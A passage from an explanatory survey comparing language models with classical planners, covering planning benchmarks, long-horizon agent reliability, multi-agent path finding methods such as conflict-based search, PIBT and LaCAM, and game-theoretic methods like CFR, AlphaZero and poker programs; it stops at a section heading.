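*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best model without special training in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. On the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, no such model reached 5%. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when told how to translate the strange words back. These results were strong evidence that the models relied on familiar wording.

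OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, then a week old, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of the problems in a version with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version. It averaged about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview averaged at least 40 seconds and cost $42 per hundred problems.

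### Frontier models against planners

These results are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder comparison, later extended to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than a thousand steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a short checklist, and had one attempt with no tools. The language models were compared with LAMA and two winners from the competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. These planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A separate program checked every plan from the language models.

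| Tasks solved (of 45) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (vehicles collecting samples) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
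| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, about as many as LAMA. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20. GPT-5 also produced the longest valid plan, which had 1,729 steps.

Renaming still lowers scores, but much less than it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 tasks to 231, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. In its working, Gemini often recognised four of the disguised domains, such as Sokoban from the pattern of boxes on a grid, so it may have made some use of remembered solutions. But it lost seven tasks in total in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised, so memory can't be the main explanation for its score.

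The overall lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks, and results varied widely between domains. The language models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, as in Spanner. They did worst in Rovers, where one plan has to coordinate up to 29 vehicles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer than half as many tasks as LAMA. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253, the sum of the best scores in each domain. These results show that language models can plan, and that the older programs are no longer clearly better at finding a valid plan.

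The planners need far less hardware and energy than the language models. They ran on a single processor core and usually finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues put the language models' energy use orders of magnitude above the planners'. The difference would matter a great deal to a warehouse operator who needs a new plan every few seconds, but not much to someone who wants one plan for an office move.

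Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models find the shortest plan. They report that Gemini 3 Pro tracked the optimum "with near-perfect precision" on problems where classical search broke down. This is true of most of its valid plans in three of the four sets of problems, but most of its plans were not valid. The detailed Blocksworld results add up to 61 valid plans from Gemini for 174 problems, against 24 from LAMA.

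The planners also had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. In three of the sets, each tower held at most one block that mattered, so a simple formula gives the shortest solution. In the example with b3 and b16, the hand takes two actions to remove each of the 7 + 3 blocks on top and two more to move b3, for a total of 22. A few lines of code written for these problems would solve them all almost instantly, but LAMA is a general planner and has no such code. Gemini 3 Pro apparently worked out the shortcut from the description, which is a real advantage over a general planner. But when each tower held two relevant blocks, most of its valid plans were 25–35% too long.

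Other tests from 2026 are less favourable to language models. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), the success rate of Claude 4.6 ranged from 56% to 98% across three domains, and that of GPT-5.2 from 6% to 64%. The smaller open-weight models run locally in *EvoPlan* (2026) scored zero on renamed Blocksworld when they planned directly. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) describes problems on which the success rate of direct planning fell almost to zero, although models could still write the problems down for a solver. Whether a language model can plan therefore depends heavily on the model and the problem.

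### Who writes the model?

In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, the language models and the planners both received a complete formal description of each task, so the test covered only the search for a plan. Writing that description is the least convenient part of using a planner. In an office or a hospital, a specialist would have to write it and keep it up to date. If the specialist left out the action "ask a colleague to move the pallet", the planner could not find a plan that uses it.

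A language model accepts an ordinary request, such as "get this parcel to room 214 before lunch", and fills in the missing details from general knowledge. That is probably a bigger practical advantage than a lead of 11 tasks out of 360. But the user can't tell from the plan alone whether the model filled in those details correctly.

Where a formal description does exist, a checker can restore soundness. It steps through the plan, tests each action's preconditions and rejects the plan at the first illegal one, which is far less work than finding a plan. Checking can't make a language model complete, however, because even twenty rejected plans don't show that no plan exists. A complete planner can prove that by searching every reachable state without finding a plan.

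This matters when the goal is impossible, for example because every suitable hospital bed is occupied and no patient can move. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27% of them as impossible and confidently produced a full plan for 54%. The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised impossible tasks in 32 of 360 attempts. Newer models may well recognise more impossible problems, but a high score on solvable problems isn't evidence that they do.

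Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried letting the models act one step at a time, with a tool for inspecting the current state. The best success rate on solvable tasks fell from 78% to 40%, although this should have been no harder, since an agent could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The models inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, even though the instructions recommended doing so when unsure. Most attempts ended with an illegal action that inspecting the state would have exposed.

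### Very long tasks

In 2026 it was still common to read that language-model agents fail on tasks with more than about a thousand steps, or tasks that last for hours or days. The usual argument is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *pᵗ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to get the length *H* at which the model succeeds with probability *s*:

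*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance at about 693 steps. A small gain in accuracy can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the same formula makes long tasks look hopeless.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by telling models which words to look up in a list and asking for a running total of the numbers beside them. Models that answered without reasoning got worse as they went along, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the context made new ones more likely. Reasoning models didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go. This result and GPT-5's 1,729-step plan in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues refute the claim about a thousand steps as a general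 rule.

A system can also go much further if it corrects errors along the way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used small models without special reasoning training on Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model handled a single move, and the system took repeated answers until one was ahead by *k* votes. If there is one wrong alternative and each vote is right with probability *p*, the right answer wins with probability

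1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the error rate per move is about one in 96 million, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle is about 99%. The calculation assumes the votes are independent. The method also needs someone to divide the task into steps beforehand, which is easy for a puzzle and much harder for most jobs.

Evidence on realistic work is more mixed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So the claim about hours and days is out of date too, at least for tasks with a checkable result. In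 its earlier plots, METR counted a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeded half the time, which is far below the reliability a hospital would want.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 long computer tasks, produced similar results. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 15 models, completed 37 tasks (48%), and only 17% of runs across all the models succeeded.

Agents are also weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A classical planner could not attempt that task, because nobody knows how to define "a useful test" as a set of facts.

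## Moving many robots without collisions

A single delivery robot in a building needs only a shortest-path program. With several hundred robots, the shortest paths cross, and a planner has to decide which robots wait, which take a detour, and in what order they move.

Researchers study this problem as multi-agent path finding. The map is a graph, usually a grid of free and blocked cells. Each agent has a start cell and a goal cell, and at every time step it either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two agents may not be in the same cell at the same time, or swap cells in one step, since they would have to drive through each other. In the usual version, an agent stays on its goal cell after it arrives, where it can block the others. The planner tries to minimise the sum of costs, which is the total number of steps the agents take to reach their goals.

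An agent on a grid has up to five options per step (four directions and waiting), so *n* agents have up to 5ⁿ joint moves. That is 25 for two agents, about 9.8 million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. A planner that ran A* on a fleet that size as if it were one large robot could not even list the options for the first step. Finding the best solution is NP-hard even in this simplified setting (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2024, *MAPF-GPT*), so no known method stays fast on every large problem.

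### Conflict-based search

Conflict-based search avoids examining most joint moves by planning for each robot separately and considering two robots together only where their plans collide. Suppose robot A has to cross a junction from west to east and robot B from south to north. Each must take four steps along its own corridor, and the corridors share one cell, X, in the middle.

1. The program plans a shortest path for each robot as if the other didn't exist. Each takes 4 steps, for a total of 8.
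2. It compares the plans and finds that both robots would be in X at step 2.
3. In any valid solution, at least one robot is somewhere else at step 2. The program therefore makes two copies of the plan. One copy forbids A to be in X at step 2, and the other forbids B.
4. In each copy it replans only the robot with the new restriction. If that is A, then A waits for one step and enters X at step 3, just as B leaves it to the north. The total is now 5 + 4 = 9. The other copy also costs 9.
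5. Neither copy contains another conflict, so the program returns one of them.

The answer is optimal because the program always continues with the copy that has the best plan, and extra restrictions can never improve a plan. However, each further conflict can double the number of copies. According to Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, optimal solvers of this kind do not scale to hundreds of agents on a crowded map. Variants that accept a solution within a fixed factor of the optimum can handle hundreds.

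### PIBT and LaCAM

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) gives up optimality and plans one step at a time. Each robot has a priority and ranks the neighbouring cells by their distance from its goal. The robot with the highest priority takes its best cell. If another robot is standing there, that robot inherits the high priority and has to move immediately.

Say robots A, B and C stand in a row in a corridor, with A at the back and an empty bay beside C. A has the highest priority, and its best cell is the one B occupies. B can only move into C's cell, which pushes C into the bay, and all three move in the same step. If there were no bay and C stood against a wall, the procedure would backtrack and A would take its next-best cell or wait. The procedure always finds a legal step, because in the worst case every robot can stay where it is.

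PIBT doesn't look beyond the next step, so a legal step may still leave robots stuck. LaCAM adds a search over arrangements of the whole fleet. It uses PIBT to propose the next arrangement and produces alternatives only when it needs them, so it never lists all 5ⁿ possibilities. It finds a solution quickly, then improves it for as long as the user allows. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) excludes a later version, LaCAM*, from its comparison because LaCAM* had already solved all the test maps in under a minute.

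### Policies that imitate a solver

Conflict-based search and LaCAM need a central computer that knows where every robot is. PIBT doesn't need one, because only robots that get in each other's way have to communicate. A learned policy could also run on each robot, using only information about its surroundings. Training the policy still requires examples to imitate or a reward, and the most successful policies have mostly learned by imitating solvers.

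Andreychuk and colleagues ran LaCAM for up to ten seconds on each of 3.75 million small problems, which used mazes and random maps with 16 to 32 agents. They turned the solutions into a billion examples of what one agent could observe and what it did next, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the action. The resulting policy, MAPF-GPT, takes as input an 11 × 11 patch of the map and details of up to 13 agents, including the one it controls.

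The network also receives the distance from each visible cell to its goal, which an ordinary shortest-path program computes. Training it without those distances cut its success rate from 97.6% to 25.8% on random maps and from 94.1% to 11.5% on warehouse maps. The network had apparently learned how to move among other robots, but relied on the shortest-path program to find its way to the goal.

MAPF-GPT beat two earlier learned methods, DCC and SCRIMP, on mazes and random maps. On warehouse maps, which MAPF-GPT had not been trained on, SCRIMP did better with more than 128 agents, possibly because it lets agents choose again when their moves clash. MAPF-GPT's smaller versions were more than 13 times as fast as SCRIMP with 192 agents. The researchers corrected SCRIMP's scores after the conference version of the paper because they had run it incorrectly.

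The maps came from *POGEMA*, a shared benchmark on which Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2024) tested 12 designed, learned and mixed methods. On standard problems, each method is scored by adding up the time every robot takes to reach its goal, then dividing the lowest total any method achieved by its own total. A method that fails scores zero. LaCAM scored highest on familiar kinds of map, on city maps unlike the training maps, and on tiny puzzles that require cooperation. MAMBA, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method, solved none of the problems on the city maps. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because LaCAM had the whole map and controlled every robot, while the learned policies had only local views. But a warehouse owner who can install a central computer has no reason to withhold the full map or central control from the planner.

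Andreychuk and colleagues tested a version of the problem where each robot gets a new goal as soon as it arrives. RHCR, a search-based planner, led on three of the four kinds of map. On the fourth, warehouse maps, Follower, which combines planned routes with a learned policy, reached 2.73 goals per time step, compared with 2.35 for RHCR and 1.27 for a fine-tuned MAPF-GPT.

### Four minutes of training and a collision rule

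A learned policy gives each robot a probability for each action, but two robots can still choose the same cell. The simplest fix is to freeze the robots that would collide. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024) introduced a better one, which runs PIBT as before but ranks the cells using all the policy's probabilities instead of distance.

Veerapaneni and colleagues showed how much difference this makes. They trained a small network to imitate a search-based solver on 19 standard benchmark maps and a few others, and held out 8 maps for testing. Their largest training set had over 700,000 examples, each giving the positions of all the agents on a map. With the freezing rule, the network did poorly on most problems however much data it had. With PIBT, a version trained for four minutes on the smallest set easily beat EPH, a reinforcement learning policy that takes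 20 hours to train, though part of the gap is because EPH had trained only on random maps. The extra data made some solutions more efficient but did not noticeably raise the success rate.

PIBT without any learning did about as well as the trained network, and its solutions were more efficient. The researchers concluded that every later study should include plain PIBT in its comparisons. The most common failure was a robot stopping on its goal and blocking another that it should have let pass first. A collision rule that looks one step ahead can't correct that, and *Judgelight* (2026) adds that such a rule also can't detect whether a robot is making progress or just moving back and forth.

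Learned policies have improved since then. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026) compares several such policies, with and without PIBT, on 2,800 problems across six kinds of map. One is MAPF-GPT-DDG, a compact successor to MAPF-GPT, introduced in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025). An attempt counts as a success if every agent reaches its goal within 128 steps.

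| Policy (number of parameters) | Success without PIBT | Success with PIBT | Cost with PIBT (LaCAM3 = 1) | Seconds per problem with PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT (1 million) | 37.4% | 80.1% | 1.48 | 2.07 |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG (2 million) | 55.0% | 80.2% | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| ReCAT, small (121,000) | 69.5% | 81.4% | 1.66 | 0.92 |
| ReCAT, larger (782,000) | 85.6% | 94.9% | 1.31 | 0.72 |

The collision rule helped every policy, but the larger ReCAT without it did better than MAPF-GPT-DDG with it, so learning can clearly contribute more than it did in 2024. ReCAT's designers built in more structure, including messages between neighbouring robots, and needed fewer parameters. The table has no row for plain PIBT, so it doesn't show how much the learned part adds. Even the best policy's cost was 31% above that of LaCAM3, a recent LaCAM that had 60 seconds per problem and also supplied ReCAT's training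 examples. (The costs include failures, with the full 128 steps charged to each agent that didn't arrive.)

Training for one kind of map can worsen performance on another. One way of training a combination of ReCAT networks raised success on warehouse maps by 15.8 percentage points over the starting network, but lowered it by 18.3 points on a striped layout that was not in the training data. The larger ReCAT gained 33.3 points on that layout, so such losses are not inevitable. In a test with 100,000 agents, it took about eight seconds per step and brought 99.7% of them to their goals, which is impressive but means that nearly 300 did not reach theirs.

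A learned policy may be most useful inside a search. LaGAT, the method in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025), uses a trained network to guide a LaCAM-style search. On the most crowded random map, it solved 93.75% of the problems within 30 seconds, compared with 75% for LaCAM3. On large, sparse maps, both were close to optimal, so the network had little to improve.

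### Language models as planners and as programmers

In *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded*, Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024) had GPT-4 choose every robot's next move, while a checker reported any collision and let the model try again. On an empty 8 × 8 grid, GPT-4 solved every problem with up to eight robots and 60% of those with sixteen. On a 32 × 32 map divided into rooms, it solved all five problems with two robots but only one of five with eight. In a maze, it failed even with two robots.

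Collisions rarely ended an attempt because the checker caught them. In 77% of the failures, the robots wandered back and forth in one area, and nearly all the others were long detours. Chen and colleagues gave three reasons. First, GPT-4 reasoned poorly about which robot should wait. In one two-robot example, it sent one robot on a detour when a single pause would have been quicker. Second, it was bad at relating a list or picture of obstacles to a route. Third, the conversation grew so long on large or complex maps that the researchers had to restart it every seven to ten steps, and the model then often sent robots back to places they had already been. Each step took 15 to 30 seconds.

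Those success rates are out of date because newer models are much better at planning, although a controller for a thousand moving robots would still need to be very fast. In August 2025, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) still described language models as performing poorly at this task, and added a network trained on the steps of an algorithm. Language models did better at choosing destinations. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), agents based on GPT-4.1 divided up goals on a grid nearly as well as an optimal solver, but assigning goals is a different task from preventing collisions along the way.

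The biggest change is that language models can now write the planner. Eder and colleagues had coding agents, with some human direction, repeatedly edit a program, run it in simulation and look for bottlenecks. The finished program runs without a language model. In their first test, which used maps from a 2024 robot-routing competition, the agents started from PIBT and other existing code. On the hardest map, with 800 robots on 819 free cells, an early version completed 54 tasks. The final version completed 4,253, 35% more than the better of the two winning entries they reran. On the four less crowded maps, the gain was 7–11%. The search took 42 hours and cost about $700.

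The second test simulated warehouses of the automation company KNAPP, some of whose staff took part in the research. The simulated robots had realistic shapes, needed time to turn and brake, and started and finished their moves at different times. In a warehouse with 65 robots, the new program completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 for KNAPP's own system. It also outperformed KNAPP's system in five other warehouses, but KNAPP had not tuned its system for those, so the first comparison is the fairest.

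The program's safety layer allows a movement only if the space the robot will sweep through is clear of every other robot's current movement and of every stationary robot. There must also still be a plan for returning the whole fleet to positions from which any robot can reach its goal. A proof shows that, under stated assumptions, the robots never collide and every order that nobody cancels or changes gets finished. The program is an algorithmic method written by AI, so it threatens the job of designing planners by hand much more than it threatens the planners themselves. The researchers admit that the code is a tangle of special cases that developers would find hard to audit.

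### DeepFleet

Amazon has hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, which gives it far more data on real traffic than academic researchers have. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes four networks trained on records of where those robots went. The networks forecast how a fleet will move and where congestion will form. Amazon hopes to use them for adaptive routing and for rescheduling work before a jam develops.

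The best network overall had 97 million parameters and learned from about five million robot-hours. In tests on seven days of records from seven floors, held out of training, it forecast 60 seconds at a time. Its predicted paths were off by 8.7 metres on average, even after an adjustment for differences in timing, but its forecast of the share of time robots lost to congestion was off by only 3.4%. A network that treated the floor as an image was off by 187% on the same measure.

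A forecast that is off by nearly nine metres can be very useful for predicting a traffic jam, but it can't keep two robots from colliding. In the simulated forecasts, a simple rule prevents collisions. The robots take turns reserving the cells they need, and a robot waits if another has already reserved one of them. The paper mentions that when two real robots compete for a cell, a live controller decides which one gets it, which suggests that collision avoidance on the warehouse floor does not depend on the forecast.

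When Amazon announced DeepFleet in mid-2025, it said the system would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. The paper's tests measure forecasting errors, so they can't confirm that figure. Company announcements are also weak evidence of lasting use. In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, Greenawalt (2025) listed DeepFleet among the advances behind Amazon's newest warehouse technology, but by February 2026 Amazon had stopped using the Blue Jay robot arm system.

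Amazon's research site has continued to publish work on designed routing methods. *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, 2026) treats moving a fleet as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move a quantity of material from one arrangement to another. The article describes an approximation that gives near-optimal routes for a fleet the size of a fulfilment centre's.

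## Playing against opponents: computing equilibria and learning by self-play

Warehouse robots get in each other's way by accident, but a poker player is trying to beat its opponent and may change tactics after finding a weakness. A planner can test a route against a map, but nobody knows in advance what an opponent will do. Game theorists therefore work out how a strategy would do against the best possible opponent, and they can apply this test to both designed and learned programs.

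### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner 1. A player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, is harder to beat, but an opponent who always plays paper still wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average profit of 0.1 per round. Against a player who chooses each option a third of the time, every reply wins, loses and draws equally often, so no opponent can expect a profit. If both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies are an equilibrium.

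Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player's average result won't fall below a fixed number, called the value of the game, whoever the opponent is. The value is 0 in rock-paper-scissors, and a loss of 0.75 for the guard in the two-door game. But an equilibrium strategy can fail to exploit a weak opponent. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

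Researchers measure the distance from equilibrium as exploitability. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write *J*(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average winnings when the players use policies π₁ and π₂, and define

exploitability = ½ [max *J*(π₁′, π₂) − min *J*(π₁, π₂′)],

where the maximum is over every policy π₁′ that player 1 could use and the minimum is over every policy π₂′ for player 2. This is the average profit of a perfect opponent who knows both policies and plays each side half the time. If both policies are "always rock", the exploitability is 1. For the 40-30-30 mix it is 0.1, and at equilibrium it is 0.

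The guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss coins, they break even on average and nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them always choose heads and the third sticks to the equilibrium strategy, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round.

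It also disappears when the players' interests are partly shared. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses the textbook case of Monica and Gary, who are choosing between a film and a football match. Monica gets 2 and Gary 1 if both go to the film, the payoffs are reversed if both go to the football, and neither gets anything if they go separately. Both outcomes in which they go together are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time, which gives them only 2/3 each on average. If Monica follows the film equilibrium and Gary the football one, they both get nothing. They could get 1.5 each on average by agreeing to toss a coin and both follow the result, but they would have to arrange that themselves, because computing the equilibria doesn't produce an agreement.

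### Regret matching

For a small zero-sum game, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find an equilibrium. Regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, does it through repeated play. A player's regret for an option is how much more that option would have won than the one actually chosen. Neller and Lanctot work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors:

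1. The player chooses rock and loses 1 to paper. Paper would have drawn, and scissors would have won 1. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2.
2. The player divides each regret by the total of 3, and uses the results as probabilities for the next round: 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.
3. The player happens to choose scissors and loses to rock. This round adds regrets of 1, 2 and 0, so the totals are now 1, 3 and 2.
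4. The next mix is 1/6 rock, 3/6 paper and 2/6 scissors.

If a total is negative, the player counts it as zero, and if no total is positive, the player chooses at random.

This would be a risky way to play for money. An opponent who knew the method could do the same calculations, predict each temporary bias and profit from it before the player corrected it. Researchers therefore use the method as a calculation, in which a program plays both sides for many rounds and returns each side's average mix. The averages settle down even though the latest mix keeps swinging.

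Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues state the theorem behind this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most ε, then their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain more than 2ε by changing only their own strategy.

*A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* contains a short proof. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be what player 1 wins on average with strategy *x* against *y*, let *v* be player 1's actual average winnings, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the average strategies. Player 1's regret is at most ε, so no fixed strategy *x* would have won more than *v* + ε against what player 2 did, which gives *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) ≤ *v* + ε. Player 2's regret is also at most ε, so no fixed strategy, *ȳ* included, would have kept player 1 below *v* − ε. That gives *u*(*x̄*, *ȳ*)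 ≥ *v* − ε. Putting the two together,

*u*(*x*, *ȳ*) ≤ *u*(*x̄*, *ȳ*) + 2ε,

and the same argument works for player 2. The proof depends on player 2's losses being exactly player 1's winnings, so it doesn't carry over to Monica and Gary.

Regret matching is hard to classify as either a designed or a learned method. It is an algorithm with a proof, but it also starts with only the rules of the game and improves by playing against itself.

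### From rock-paper-scissors to poker

Poker players make a series of decisions without seeing each other's cards. An information set contains all the situations that a player can't tell apart at a decision, given what they know. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set.

Kuhn poker is a toy game with only 12 information sets. Each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Player 1 can bet a second chip, and player 2 can then fold or call. If player 2 calls, the higher card wins. Suppose player 2 holds the 2 and player 1 bets. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two chips if player 1 is bluffing with the 1 and loses two if player 1 has the 3.

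At the start, both sides choose at random, so the bet is equally likely to come from either card and calling breaks even on average. Player 2's mix of half calling and half folding loses 0.5 on average, so the regret for not calling is 0.5. CFR multiplies this by the chance that the deal and player 1's choices lead to this decision, here 1/6, which gives a weighted regret of 1/12. The regret is called "counterfactual" because the weighting leaves out player 2's own earlier choices, as if player 2 had been trying to reach this decision.

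Player 2 responds by calling every time. Player 1's bluffs now lose, so player 1 comes to regret them and bluffs less, although nobody tells the program how often to bluff. Calling and folding are equally good for player 2 once player 1 bets with the 3 three times as often as with the 1. A call then averages (2 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1, the same as a fold.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets. Reducing the regret at each information set separately is therefore enough to bring the whole strategy close to equilibrium.

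Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has nearly 10¹⁸ game states. That was too many for the computers of the time, so Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar card sequences and solved a smaller game with about 1.65 × 10¹² states. The computation took two billion rounds and less than 14 days on four processors. Within the smaller game, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the program, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds. Like a classical planner's guarantee, that figure holds only for the model the designers supplied, so it doesn't cover opponents who distinguish between hands that the program groups together.

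### AlphaZero: a learned evaluation inside a search

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, so a program can choose moves by looking ahead, without bluffing or guessing what its opponent holds. It can't look ahead to the end of the game, so older chess programs stopped after some number of moves and scored the position with a formula that people had written. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, replaced the formula with a network trained entirely on games the program played against itself.

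The network takes a position as input and produces two outputs, a probability *P* for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average estimate found so far beyond that move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* is a constant. A promising move gets attention at first because *P* is high, and it keeps that attention only if *Q* turns out high as well. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. After several hundred passes, it chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

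Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the final results. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn produces better training examples. In chess, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, by 155 games to 6 in a thousand-game match, with the rest drawn. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its learned evaluation made up for a search a thousand times smaller, but it still needed a search algorithm designed by people.

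Learning from self-play can fail even on simple games. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports that learning patterns was not enough to master Nim. In Nim, players take turns to remove any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. The perfect strategy is to write the row sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and reducing the row of 3 to 1 makes it even. This rule fits in a few lines of code and works for rows of any size. Go has no known rule like this. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) notes that people have also found Go positions that self-play programs misplay but relative beginners don't.

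### Libratus and Pluribus

AlphaZero's method doesn't transfer directly to poker, because the value of a poker position depends on how the opponent would play with other cards. In the Kuhn poker example, calling was worth 0 or −1 depending on how often player 1 bluffed with a different card. A search limited to the present hand can't compute that value.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with this problem mainly by computing equilibria. Before its match in January 2017, it used a version of CFR to compute a rough strategy, or "blueprint", for a simplified form of two-player no-limit hold'em. During play, it used search on the later betting rounds to solve the rest of the hand again in much finer detail, under a constraint that kept the opponent from doing better than the blueprint would have allowed. Overnight it worked out replies to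 the bet sizes its opponents had used most. It used no neural network and no records of human games. It beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, by 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hundred hands. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it made aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players didn't use at the time.

Pluribus extended this approach to six players in 2019. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $150. It searched only a limited number of moves ahead, and modelled each player as continuing from there in any of four styles, such as one that raised more often. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about five big blinds per hundred hands.

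With six players, the theorem about regrets gives no guarantee. Gibson (2013) had already noted in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that theorists understood much less about regret minimisation beyond two-player zero-sum games, even though it had produced winning programs for three-player poker. Pluribus is therefore evidence that the algorithm works beyond the games its theory covers, but people had to judge it by its results, as they would a learned program.

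*Student of Games* (2021) combined the two traditions in one program that could play both chess and poker, using a CFR-based search and a learned network to evaluate positions. On Leduc poker, a small research game, exploitability fell with more training and with more search, as a theorem predicted. Standard reinforcement learning by self-play has no such guarantee.

### General learning methods against game-theoretic ones

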